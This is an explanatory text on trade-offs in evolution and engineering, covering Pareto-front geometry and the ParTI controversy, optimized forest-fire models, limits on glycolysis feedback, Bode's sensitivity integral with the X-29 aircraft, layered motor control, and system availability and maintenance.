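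The correlation is positive whenever s²/(m² + s²) is larger than 4v, which means that individuals differ more in what they acquire than in how they divide it, with both differences measured roughly relative to their averages. Traits can therefore correlate positively across individuals even though each individual faces a trade-off. Expensive vans that beat cheap ones on both payload and range show the same pattern, and AI models whose benchmark scores rise together may show it too. An experimenter can still detect the trade-off by giving every animal the same ration, or by making an animal invest more in one trait and measuring the effect on the other.

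### Archetypes, lines and triangles

Correlations can hide a trade-off, but the overall shape of the data may reveal one. Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space*, proposed a way to detect trade-offs from measured traits alone. Each organism is a point in a space whose axes are traits, such as beak length and depth. Each task has one best set of trait values, which they call the *archetype*, and performance at the task falls with distance from it.

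Suppose two tasks have archetypes A and B, and an animal x lies off the line segment between them. Let x′ be the point where the perpendicular from x meets the line through A and B. If x′ is on the segment, an animal there would be better at both tasks, so x is dominated. This follows from Pythagoras, since the squared distance from x to either archetype is the squared distance from x′ to that archetype plus the squared distance from x to x′. If x′ is beyond one end of the segment, the archetype at that end is closer than x to both archetypes, so x is also dominated. No point on the segment dominates another, because moving towards one archetype means moving away from the other. The best compromises therefore fill the segment from A to B.

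For three tasks they fill a triangle with the archetypes at its corners. Any point outside the triangle is farther from all three corners than the nearest point of the triangle is, so it is dominated. To see that points inside survive, write such a point as a weighted average of the corners, x = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₃, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. For any other point y,

θ₁|y − a₁|² + θ₂|y − a₂|² + θ₃|y − a₃|² = θ₁|x − a₁|² + θ₂|x − a₂|² + θ₃|x − a₃|² + |y − x|².

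The last term is positive, so y's weighted total of squared distances is larger than x's. Therefore y is farther than x from at least one corner and does worse at that corner's task.

A species' habitat determines where it ends up on the line or triangle. Suppose performance at each task falls with the square of the distance from that task's archetype, and fitness is a weighted sum of two performances. A species for which the first task carries 70% of the weight should then lie 70% of the way from the second archetype to the first.

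The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Each task has a single best phenotype.
- Performance falls with distance from it, and all tasks use the same measure of distance.
- Better performance at any task raises fitness.
- Habitats change how much a task matters but leave performance at it unchanged.
- Selection has had enough time and genetic variation to bring each species to the frontier.

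The species also have to come from varied enough habitats, or they will fill only part of the shape.

Sheftel and colleagues worked out what happens without some of these assumptions. If cracking seeds depends mostly on beak depth and probing flowers mostly on beak length, the two tasks have different measures of distance, and the line between their archetypes becomes part of a hyperbola. This curve is nearly straight unless at least one task is far more sensitive to some combinations of traits than to others. Three tasks usually give a triangle with curved edges, but in extreme cases the frontier breaks into as many as four pieces. If a range of phenotypes is equally good at one task, the frontier for two tasks starts at the edge of that range.

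Leaving out traits can also cause problems, depending on how distance is measured. With one common measure it does no harm, because a triangle projected onto fewer traits is still a triangle or a line, but with other measures the projection can have a more complicated shape. The looser versions of the theory are more realistic, but they allow more shapes, so finding one is weaker evidence for the theory. Sheftel and colleagues, for example, fitted a triangle with three hyperbolic edges to bat data by hand.

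### Five data sets and a test for triangles

In 29 species of rodents, the relative areas of the three molars fall roughly on a line. It runs from herbivores, whose three molars are equal in size, to carnivores, which have a ratio of 2:1:0 and so no third molar. Omnivores lie between them, and a species exactly halfway would have a ratio of 3:2:1. This pattern fits a trade-off between two diets, but the measurements came from a study that set out to predict tooth shape from the way teeth develop. If the growth of one molar affects the next, development alone could keep species on the line.

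The second line comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. Shoval and colleagues used measurements of gene activity as the bacteria went from fast growth to a standstill. The 200 genes that varied most fell mainly into two groups, one for growth and one for surviving stress. Over time, the bacteria moved along a nearly straight line from mostly growth genes to mostly stress genes, and the line was very similar in four growth media. A trade-off is plausible because a cell that makes more of one protein has less capacity for others. However, the researchers expressed each gene's activity as a share of the total, so when one share rises, the others must fall on average. This calculation may explain some of the opposition between the groups.

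Shoval and colleagues devised a statistical test for the other three examples, which are triangles. The test uses the *t-ratio*, which is the area of the smallest triangle that encloses the data points divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A perfect triangle has a ratio of 1, a circle about 1.65 and a square 2. The test builds 10,000 random data sets by drawing the two coordinates of each point separately from their observed values, which destroys any relation between the coordinates. The p-value is the fraction of these random sets with a lower t-ratio than the real data.

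| Data | Traits plotted | Proposed tasks | t-ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's ground finches, 6 species | Body size and beak shape | Crushing hard seeds, eating small seeds, feeding on cactus | 1.07 | below 0.0001 |
| Leaf-cutter ants, 1 species | Head width and relative length of poison sac | Nursing and gardening, foraging, soldiering | 1.09 | below 0.0001 |
| Bats, 108 species | Body mass and wing aspect ratio | Catching small insects in vegetation, hunting high-flying insects, taking large prey | 1.13 | below 0.03 |

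The finch data consisted of five measurements of the wing, leg and beak. Two combinations of these measurements, mostly reflecting body size and beak shape, accounted for 99% of the variation. The large ground finch, the small ground finch and the cactus finch sit near the corners, and the medium ground finch, which eats a wide range of seeds, lies between them. Among the ants, the small workers that tend the nest have small poison sacs. The poison sac makes the scent that marks trails, which these workers don't need because they stay in the nest.

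The evidence is weakest for the bat triangle. One extreme species near a corner makes the triangle look more statistically significant, and Shoval and colleagues say that removing that species can raise the p-value. They think diet partly makes up for this, because all four species nearest that corner hunt in a way that is very rare among the other bats.

### The dispute over ancestry

A low p-value in this test means that the data are more triangular than they would be if the two traits were unrelated and every point were independent. It does not show that the animals are good compromises. Species inherit traits from common ancestors, so related species cluster together in the data. If a few old lineages drift in different directions, they can leave groups of species at the corners of a triangle without any selection.

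Shoval's group later built the test into a program called ParTI (Pareto Task Inference), which also handles more traits and more corners. Sun and Zhang, in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, ran it on simulated data in which nothing had been optimised. For each of 100 family trees of 100 species, they simulated 100 traits drifting at random. ParTI found a significant Pareto front for 75 of the trees, whereas a sound test at the usual 5% level would have found one for about five. When they used trees on which all species were equally related, ParTI found none.

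ParTI users often check a front by looking for features that are unusually common near each corner, such as a particular diet. This check did not rule out false fronts in Sun and Zhang's simulations. When they simulated yes-or-no features that also drifted at random, every corner had distinctive features in 72 of the 75 false fronts. Groups within one species also produced false fronts. With three simulated populations that mixed about as much as African, European and Asian people have, ParTI reported triangles more than 95% of the time.

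Their other complaint was about the researcher's choices of which traits to drop, how to rescale the data, how many corners to look for and which algorithm to use. On purely random traits from unrelated individuals, ParTI gave false results 4% of the time, as it should. When Sun and Zhang tried ten cut-offs for dropping traits, which meant 40 analyses of each data set, at least one analysis gave a significant result in 81% of the data sets. Forty independent tests with a 4% error rate would give 80%, so the increase is about what we would expect by chance.

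Sun and Zhang also tested ParTI on real data from 1,484 yeast strains, each lacking a different gene. Experimenters had only just removed the genes, so the strains had not had time to adapt through evolution. ParTI nevertheless found a triangle in their gene activity, with corners for mitochondria, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis. It found almost the same triangle in repeated measurements of ordinary yeast, which suggests that differences between batches had produced the pattern. They concluded that almost all the fronts found with ParTI should count as false until better methods confirm them.

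Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t‐ratio test*, reached a similar conclusion about the original test and proposed a replacement that takes the family tree into account. Under the new test, the ground finches no longer supported the theory. Neither did two later examples, the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid) and the life histories of mammals.

Shoval's group and its collaborators (Adler, Tendler and colleagues) replied in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* that the criticisms were baseless. They first attacked the replacement test, which can't show much about the triangle in the real data. It compares the real data with artificial data that sometimes exceed the real range by a factor of ten or more, and its artificial triangles for the ammonites were on average 13 times as large as the real one. It also missed triangles in control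 data where ancestry played no part.

They then presented their own control, SibSwap, which shuffles traits only between species that share an immediate ancestor. For instance, two sister species with traits (2, 3) and (3, 1) might become (2, 1) and (3, 3). The shuffled data keep nearly all the family structure, so if ancestry alone had produced a triangle, they should be just as triangular as the real data. In Adler and colleagues' simulations of random drift, SibSwap rejected the false triangles. The triangles in the real data passed the test, with p-values of 0.012 for the ammonites and 0.024 for the mammals.

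The ammonites provide separate, good evidence against ancestry as the explanation for the triangle. Only five genera survived a mass extinction 359 million years ago and only two survived another 252 million years ago, and both times their descendants filled the same triangle again. Descendants of so few survivors are unlikely to drift into the same triangle twice. This doesn't settle whether the triangle reflects tasks, because coiled shells have the same geometric constraints and grow in much the same way after an extinction as before it.

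Adler and colleagues also answered the other criticisms. They shuffled traits within ancestry groups, which left Sun and Zhang's simulated triangle almost intact (p = 0.09) but broke up a triangle in brain tumour data (p below 0.001). They replied that Sun and Zhang had named no paper that used flexible analysis, and that their own group published only results that held up under different analysis choices. They suggested that the repeated yeast samples had grown in slightly different conditions and were responding in ways that evolution had shaped, so the triangle could be real, but said that this would need independent experiments before anyone published it. ParTI found no triangle among the 703 strains whose gene activity clearly differed from that of normal yeast.

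Despite the word "baseless", both sides agree that the original shuffling can produce false triangles when species are related, and Adler and colleagues' own simulations show it. A p-value from the original test is therefore poor evidence by itself. The ammonite and mammal triangles have passed a stricter test, though the group that proposed the triangles also designed that test. The reply gives no SibSwap result for the ground finches, the best-known example. With six finch species, there are at most six independent points, which are too few to tell a triangle from chance.

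Studies of a single ant species or of bacteria in a flask don't have to account for relatedness between species, but they have similar problems. For example, successive measurements of the same culture are also not independent.

*Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* has since applied SibSwap to a triangle formed by 1,345 species of four-limbed animals and their relatives. It cuts the family tree at different dates between 355 and 20 million years ago and shuffles within the groups that existed at each date, rather than only between immediate siblings. A cut about 255 million years ago gives the four classes of tetrapods, and later cuts give smaller groups. Repeating the test at many dates shows how far a triangle depends on old splits or on recent ones, which a single p-value can't show.

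### Testing performance directly

Shuffling the data cannot show that an animal near a corner is good at the task someone has assigned to it. Some experiments on the archetypes haven't shown this either. In one case that Adler and colleagues cite, a ParTI analysis suggested that a type of cell found in tumours had an unexpected immune function, and new experiments confirmed that the cells made the proteins needed for that function. This was a discovery about the cells, but as Sun and Zhang argue, confirming what cells near a corner do doesn't show that they do it better than any other cells could.

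Shoval and colleagues named results that would refute the theory in a particular case. One is an organism from the middle of the triangle that does better at a task than an organism near that task's corner. Another is a mutant that beats the existing organisms at every task, which would show that they were never on the frontier. Testing for either requires measuring performance, which is much easier than measuring fitness in the wild.

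A researcher could offer every ground finch species hard seeds, small seeds and cactus flowers, and record how much food each bird gets per minute. The large ground finch should be fastest with hard seeds, and the other species should be slower the more their beaks differ from its beak. If the medium ground finch cracked hard seeds faster than the large one, either the triangle or the tasks assigned to its corners would be wrong.

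Microbes allow a stronger test because they evolve within weeks. An experimenter could grow a mutant that is worse than its ancestor at every task for many generations in conditions that require all the tasks. If the theory holds and the mutant population has enough genetic variation, its descendants should move back towards the line or triangle. If they became better at every task while moving away from the line or triangle, that shape would not be a Pareto frontier, however low its p-value.

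## Robustness against efficiency

Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, can sometimes prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, which measurements of beaks and wings can only suggest. Many of its proofs concern *robustness*, the ability to maintain performance when the system or its surroundings change in specified ways. Robustness often conflicts with efficiency, because spare parts, safety margins and regulating machinery use resources that could otherwise go into output.

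In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances. Calling a rocket "robust" without naming the property and the disturbances is therefore not very informative. Under this definition, even efficiency is a kind of robustness to scarce resources.

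On its first flight, the European rocket Ariane 5 had two flight control computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. Shortly after launch, the same software fault crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer, and the rocket was destroyed. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use at that stage of the flight. Because both computers ran the same code, the backup protected the rocket against a hardware failure in one computer but not against a software error, and a third identical computer would not have helped.

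*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains how engineers guard against both kinds of failure. A system that follows the majority of its channels needs 2f + 1 of them to survive f failures, so three for one failure and five for two. This doesn't protect against design errors that all the channels share, so some aircraft use channels that differ. The Airbus A320 has four, built from two brands of microprocessor, with software that different teams wrote in different programming languages. Such channels never agree exactly, which makes it harder to decide when one has failed. These measures add weight and expense without improving a flight on which nothing goes wrong.

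### A forest planted for the expected fire

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that optimisation itself makes systems robust to some disturbances and fragile to others. A design tuned to the disturbances its maker expects performs very well under them but becomes very sensitive to any others, a result they called "highly optimized tolerance". *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a model forest.

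The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and some cells are more likely to be hit than others. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burnt every tree connected to the first. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

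Suppose first that the forester can choose only how many trees to plant, and that the trees grow in random cells. On a sparse grid, the trees form small clusters and a fire burns little. Above a critical density, about 59% on a very large grid, one cluster stretches across the whole forest. At 80% density, nearly every tree belongs to that cluster, so the spark hits it about 80% of the time and then burns about 80% of the grid. The average yield is about 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. With random planting, the yield is highest near the critical density.

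Carlson and Doyle also modelled a forest in which the position of each tree is chosen. They started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each in the cell that gave the highest expected yield at that step, a procedure they compare to natural selection. The density passed the critical value without any drop in yield, and the yield eventually exceeded 0.9. The trees formed compact patches separated by lines of empty cells, which acted as firebreaks. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common, because firebreaks do the most good where fires often start.

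*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves the model mathematically and finds that the best patch area is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3. In a simplified case where the eastern half of a forest gets eight sparks for every one in the west, the western patches should be four times as large, say 4 hectares against 1 hectare. With the same total length of firebreak, a forester could instead make every patch 1.78 hectares. The table shows what varying the patch size gains and risks, measured by the average area that one spark burns.

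| Where sparks land | Tailored patches (ha) | Equal patches (ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 9 in the east, as expected | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Half in each | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| 8 in 9 in the west | 3.67 | 1.78 |

Tailoring the patches cuts the expected loss by a quarter, but if the sparks move west, the tailored forest loses about twice as much as the plain one. It is also more sensitive to mistakes. A single tree growing in a firebreak can join two patches, so a fire in the west could burn 8 hectares instead of 4. After the same mistake in the plain forest, a fire would burn 3.56 hectares.

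Much of this fragility in the model comes from the choice of objective, and a forester can remove it with little loss of average yield. Newman and colleagues point out that maximising average yield treats one fire that destroys everything as no worse than many small fires with the same total. They replaced yield with a measure that penalises large losses more than proportionally. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.888, and the new design ruled out fires that burn the whole forest. They expect such forests to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and shifts in the sparks too, because the largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. Levins's growth rule for alternating wet and dry years penalises rare disasters in a similar way.

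### Self-organized criticality as a rival explanation

In the optimised forest, fire sizes roughly follow a *power law*, meaning that the chance of a fire larger than a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Very large fires are much more common than under a bell curve. The sizes of power outages and many other disasters follow a similar pattern, and physicists already had another explanation for this pattern.

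The rival explanation is *self-organized criticality*. *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder* explains that such a system moves to its critical point without outside adjustment. The standard example is another forest model, by Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl, in which trees keep growing in random empty cells and lightning occasionally starts a fire. Fires stay small while the forest is sparse, so trees accumulate until the forest is dense enough for a fire to clear a large area. The density therefore stays near a critical value, where both tree clusters and fires occur in all sizes. According to *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, the model is obviously too simple but reproduces some properties of real wildfires well.

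The two theories disagree about why large disasters happen. In a self-organised forest, a large fire needs no special cause, because the same growth and burning that produce small fires occasionally produce a huge one. In an optimised forest, large fires happen where the design provides little protection because fires there are rare. The theories also predict different responses to change. Moving the sparks or filling a few empty cells makes almost no difference to a random forest at the critical density, but it can ruin an optimised one. Carlson and Doyle suggest using this difference as a test, since a system is probably highly optimised if small rearrangements radically change how it behaves.

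Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle, in *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, connected the two pictures by gradually increasing the forester's control over the planting. When the forester can adjust only one number, optimisation produces a forest at the critical density. Each further adjustable number allows a finer pattern of patches and moves the best forest further from criticality.

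Both mechanisms produce a power law, so finding one can't settle the dispute. The slope is more informative, and it is evidence against the optimised forest as a description of real ones. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires at least 100 times as large are 1,000 times as rare, but in records of real forest fires they are only about 10 times as rare. Carlson and Doyle stress that they never meant the model to represent real forests. Their point about fragility also doesn't depend on a power law, as the forest with only two patch sizes shows.

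### How a cell pays for a steady energy supply

A forester can avoid the worst fires by giving up a little yield. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) studied a limit that is much harder to avoid. Cells use a small molecule called ATP for energy, and they make some of it by breaking down glucose, a process called glycolysis. The early steps use up two molecules of ATP and the later steps produce four. So when demand for ATP rises, the cell has to use more ATP just when it is running short.

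The model has two quantities, the amount of ATP (y) and the amount of half-processed sugar (x), and three reactions. An enzyme called PFK spends q units of ATP to make one unit of x. A second enzyme, PK, turns that unit into q + 1 units of ATP. The rest of the cell uses ATP at a rate of 1 + δ, where δ is a change in demand. This gives

dx/dt = (PFK rate) − (PK rate)

dy/dt = −q × (PFK rate) + (q + 1) × (PK rate) − (1 + δ).

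ATP also inhibits both enzymes, so production slows when there is plenty of ATP and speeds up when there is little. This is the feedback that steadies the supply. In the model,

PFK rate = 2yᵃ/(1 + y²ʰ) and PK rate = 2kx/(1 + y²ᵍ).

The feedback has strength h on PFK and g on PK. The later reactions run at speed k, and a is how strongly ATP, as an ingredient, speeds up PFK. The units are such that y = 1 when demand is normal.

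Suppose demand rises slightly and stays there. Once the cell has settled, both enzymes must run at a rate of 1 + δ. Near y = 1, a small change Δy in ATP changes the PFK rate by (a − h)Δy, so this must equal δ. The *steady-state error*, the lasting change in ATP per unit of extra demand, is therefore

|Δy/δ| = 1/(h − a).

Stronger feedback on PFK makes the error smaller, but the cell can't increase it indefinitely. When ATP falls, stronger feedback makes PFK work harder, and PFK spends ATP before PK has produced any. The first effect of the correction is to make the shortage worse. If the feedback is too strong, the system overshoots again and again, and the ATP level oscillates instead of settling. Chandra and colleagues show that the supply is stable only if

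0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q))/q.

Combining the two results gives the bound:

|Δy/δ| > q/(k + g(1 + q)).

The error must be larger if the cell invests more ATP up front (high q), and it can be smaller if the later reactions are faster (high k) or if ATP also regulates PK (high g). For real glycolysis, q and a are both 1, which gives these values:

| k | g | Error must exceed | What the cell pays, compared with the first row |
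|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | More enzyme, or more efficient enzyme, for the later reactions |
| 3 | 1 | 1/5 | The same, plus a more complex PK enzyme that ATP can regulate |

A 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by more than 10% in the first cell, but the drop can be just over 2% in the third. Getting that close to the bound also requires strong feedback on PFK, with h near 6, which requires a PFK enzyme that is more complex or binds ATP very tightly.

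Approaching the limit also makes ATP less stable. In the second cell, raising h from 2 to 3 halves the error from 1 to 1/2 but makes ATP swing more before it settles. At h = 4, where the formula gives an error of 1/3, the swings never stop. Biologists have studied oscillations in glycolysis since the 1960s without finding a function for them. Chandra and colleagues argue that the oscillations have no function and are a side effect of combining a steady supply with machinery that takes few resources.

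If h − 1 is less than 2g, regulating PK also keeps the supply stable however small k is, so random variation in the number of enzymes can't start an oscillation. Most estimates for real cells meet this condition. Cells seem to have gained robustness, with a more complicated enzyme as the drawback.

Chandra and colleagues also tried to push yeast towards instability. They grew cells on ethanol, which lowers the amount of some of the later enzymes, starved them briefly and then switched them to glucose without oxygen. Some of these cells fluctuated before settling, as the model predicts for low k, whereas cells grown on glucose did not. None of the cells oscillated permanently. The result fits the theory only qualitatively, and Chandra and colleagues say that the model has little power to predict exact numbers.

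### Bode's integral

The steady-state error describes the response to a lasting change in demand, but real demand fluctuates, and even a temporary loss of ATP can kill a cell. Engineers therefore ask how a system responds to disturbances at every frequency ω. The *sensitivity* |S(ω)| is the size of the response with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Feedback halves the effect of a disturbance when |S(ω)| is 0.5 and doubles it when |S(ω)| is 2.

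In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, who designed amplifiers, found that sensitivity obeys a kind of conservation law. If the system would be stable without feedback, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Stein compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. If the system is unstable without feedback, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable motions, so total amplification must exceed total suppression.

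Suppose feedback halves all disturbances from 0 to 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9, to the integral. If feedback offsets this evenly over the next 10 radians per second, it doubles the disturbances there. If it does so over the next 40, it amplifies them by only 19%.

Stein argues that real hardware prevents engineers from spreading the amplification over such an enormous range of frequencies that they would hardly notice it, even though the theory seems to allow this. That would require the whole loop to behave precisely as designed at very high frequencies, where metal bends, motors lag and computers sample too slowly. Beyond some frequency, the *available bandwidth*, designers can count on little except that the loop's response dies away, so the amplification has to fit below that frequency.

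The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, shows how this limit affects efficiency. In a stable aircraft, the tail pushes down to balance the lift of the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers avoided much of this waste by making the aircraft unstable in pitch and relying on computers to keep it level. In the worst case, without control, a small pitch error would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds, which Stein compares to balancing a stick one foot long.

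Let p be the growth rate of the instability, Ω₁ the frequency up to which the designers want good control and Ωₐ the available bandwidth. For the kind of response they wanted, Bode's integral makes the peak sensitivity at least

exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, this is about 1.7. A stable aircraft with the same hardware could get it down to about 1.08. Military rules required the control loop to tolerate a timing error of 45 degrees of a cycle before losing stability, and the best loop of this shape tolerated 35 degrees. Several design teams looked for a better controller and argued about who was making a mistake, but none found one, and the X-29 flew only because it was exempted from the requirement.

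In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rechecked this calculation at NASA and found that Stein's figure of 40 was about right but that his explanation was wrong. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. Grauer traced it to the motors that move the control surfaces and to the control program, which had raised the limit from about 25. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on design. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, an estimate based on the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than detailed models did. This estimate is useful for seeing why a design is in trouble but too imprecise for creating one. In a detailed model of the X-29, the integral matched the predicted value to every decimal place that Grauer reports.

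As Grauer states it, the theorem requires a linear system, meaning one whose response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each. The system must have one input and one output, and its behaviour must not change over time. The response around the loop must fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. The feedback must keep the system stable and can't use information about the future. Other versions of the theorem cover time delays and several inputs.

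A cell that uses ATP to make ATP faces a stricter version of this limit. Chandra and colleagues show that when such a cell damps disturbances at some frequencies, the amplification that offsets this must occur mostly at frequencies below about k/q, where k reflects enzyme speed and q is the amount of ATP used at the start. Slow enzymes or a large initial use of ATP therefore confine the amplification to a narrow band, where it must be stronger.

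### Which designs the limits cover

These proofs apply only to designs that meet their assumptions, so a cleverer design might avoid the limits. The steady-state bound for glycolysis is the easiest to avoid, because it assumes that the strength of the feedback is constant. A controller that keeps track of past errors and corrects for them could reduce the steady-state error to zero.

But such a controller still has limits. Chandra and colleagues proved that under any linear controller acting on PFK, the response of ATP to demand is at least q/(k + qg) at some frequency. For the three cells in the table, this bound is 1, 1/3 and 1/4. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017), Siami, Motee and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity. They studied the ratio of the total deviation of ATP over time to the total size of the disturbance, and found the same lower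 limit for any feedback on PFK that keeps the system stable. They also found that better performance becomes harder to achieve as the chain of reactions grows longer.

Most of the remaining ways to ease the limits have drawbacks. A cell can add feedback from the half-processed sugars, which relaxes the limits but lowers efficiency. An aircraft designer can fit a conventional tail, which adds drag and weight. Organisms can also use foresight. Eyes and ears detect some disturbances before they arrive, and daily body clocks anticipate sunrise. Feedback otherwise reacts only to the present and the past, and Chandra and colleagues say this kind of foresight can greatly ease the limits.

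Even so, the proofs are useful because they show a designer which assumption must be dropped. The glycolysis proofs are about a model that leaves out much of what real cells contain. Chandra and colleagues report that most of the details they added to the model made the trade-offs worse.

### Combining fast, crude parts with slow, accurate ones

A system benefits most from looking ahead when it has parts that can use the information. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) examines how a mountain biker stays on a bumpy, winding trail with nerves that are either slow or inaccurate.

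A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. In the model, the information rate R and the delay T are related by R = λT, where λ depends on how much tissue and energy the nerve gets. The nerve from the inner ear's balance organ has about 20,000 fibres averaging 3 micrometres in diameter, and it helps move the eyes within about 10 milliseconds of a head movement. The optic nerve has about a million fibres of 0.6 micrometres, and corrections based on vision take about 100 milliseconds.

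If you hold your head still and wave a hand in front of your eyes, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second. If you hold the hand still and shake your head, the hand stays sharp at much higher speeds, because the eyes then rely on the fast nerve.

For a rider with a single control loop, the worst-case distance from the middle of the trail, relative to the size of the disturbances, is at least

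T + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

The first term is the error from reacting late, and the second is the error from imprecise signals. T is the delay after a disturbance strikes, so it drops to zero if the rider sees the disturbance early enough. The rider can see bends in the trail in advance, but usually not bumps. A planning layer can therefore handle the bends with a slow, accurate nerve without losing anything, while a reflex layer handles the bumps with a fast, crude one.

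The formulas show how much this helps. In one of Nakahira and colleagues' settings, λ is 0.1 for both layers, bumps and bends are equally large, and the rider sees 100 time steps ahead. The smallest possible total error is about 9.8 if both layers must use the same kind of nerve, and about 7.1 if each can have its own. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the reflex layer, where faster nerves are still less accurate, and better planning can't reduce that part.

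Nakahira and colleagues tested part of this with four people who steered along a trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. The model predicts that the errors from bumps and bends add up. Over time, the error with both present correlated at 0.57 with the sum of the errors from each alone, and the two did not differ significantly. This fits the prediction, but a test on four people could easily miss a real difference. The participants also sat in a chair, so the jolts couldn't shake their view of the trail. On a real bike they would, and the errors might not simply add.

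Engineers use the same principle. Powerful motors tend to be imprecise, but precise sensors are cheap. Alderson and Doyle describe how feedback between the two gives a machine nearly the power of the motor and the precision of the sensor. In both cases, specialised parts make up a generalist whole. If a task divides into jobs that suit different parts, a trade-off that limits each part may limit the whole less.

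Combining layers does not remove the limits on their parts. No arrangement of nerves can carry more information than the nerves carry separately, and every extra layer needs tissue and energy. Bode's integral still applies to feedback within a layer. Layers can also make a system fragile in new ways, because they suit the tasks that evolution or training prepared them for. A rider can follow the trail and absorb bumps at the same time because separate layers do the two jobs. Texting while riding is likely to cause a crash because it needs the same eyes and attention as planning the route.

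## Maintenance and repair

A robust design keeps performing through the disturbances its designer planned for, but eventually a part breaks or wears out. *Maintainability* is how quickly and cheaply people, or the system itself, can keep it working or restore it after a fault. *Reliability* is the chance that the system runs for a stated time without failing. A tyre is robust to nails if it still works with one in it, reliable if it lasts for years on ordinary roads, and maintainable if a driver can change it in ten minutes.

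### Availability

Reliability and maintainability together determine *availability*, the share of time for which a system is in working order:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time).

Suppose machine A fails more than three times as often as machine B but takes a tenth of the time to repair.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 300 hours | 1,000 hours |
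| Mean repair time | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Availability | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Time out of action per year | 29 hours | 87 hours |
| Failures per year | 29 | 9 |
| Chance of running 24 hours without a failure | 92% | 98% |

The values in the last row, e^(−24/300) for A and e^(−24/1,000) for B, hold if failures are equally likely at any moment. A is better for a firm that loses money for every hour a machine stands idle, while B is better for a pump that keeps a patient alive, because each failure is dangerous however short the repair. B would match A's availability if its repairs took 3 hours and 20 minutes.

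The formula treats all hours as equally valuable. If a factory works only by day, repairs at night cost it no production.

### How organisms keep themselves working

An adult human body replaces about 330 billion of its 30 trillion cells every day, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021). About 90% of the replaced cells are blood cells, which are light, so a day's new cells weigh a little under 100 grams. Cells of the gut lining last only a few days, while the paper classes brain and heart muscle cells as non-renewable.

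Cells also keep breaking down and rebuilding their proteins. Norman, Cortese and colleagues (2026), in *The myth of the metabolic baseline*, put this turnover at 18% to 25% of the energy an animal uses at rest. For a person who uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, that would be about 290 to 400 kilocalories. According to *Protein turnover in plants*, turnover can take 10% to 75% of a plant's respiration, and it uses about 1.3 ATP to break down each amino acid and 5 to assemble it into a new protein. Replacing a protein of 400 amino acids therefore uses roughly 2,500 ATP.

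Much of an animal's maintenance seems to happen during sleep. Norman and colleagues attribute 90% of the energy used for protein synthesis to sleep, though they warn that their figures are rough. A leading hypothesis is that sleep exists partly because animals can't do some maintenance while awake. If so, sleep is a kind of scheduled maintenance, and an animal that sleeps eight hours a day is available only 67% of the time.

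Wounds can also take weeks to heal. Matsumoto-Oda, Utsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-species differences in wound-healing rate*, found that wounds narrowed by about 0.61 mm a day in baboons and 0.25 mm a day in people. At those rates, a wound 10 mm wide closes in about 16 days in a baboon and 40 in a person. The human patients were not typical, since their average age was 69 and they had just had skin tumours removed, although age made no significant difference to healing rate among them.

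Repair can leave an animal less energy for growth. *Past energy allocation overwhelms current energy stresses in determining energy allocation trade‐offs* reports that shore crabs with regrown limbs had grown less and stored less energy. But this trade-off may not appear when food is plentiful. In *Seasonal and reproductive effects on wound healing in the flight membranes*, captive bats that were nursing young healed their wings as fast as other females. They had unlimited food and may have eaten more.

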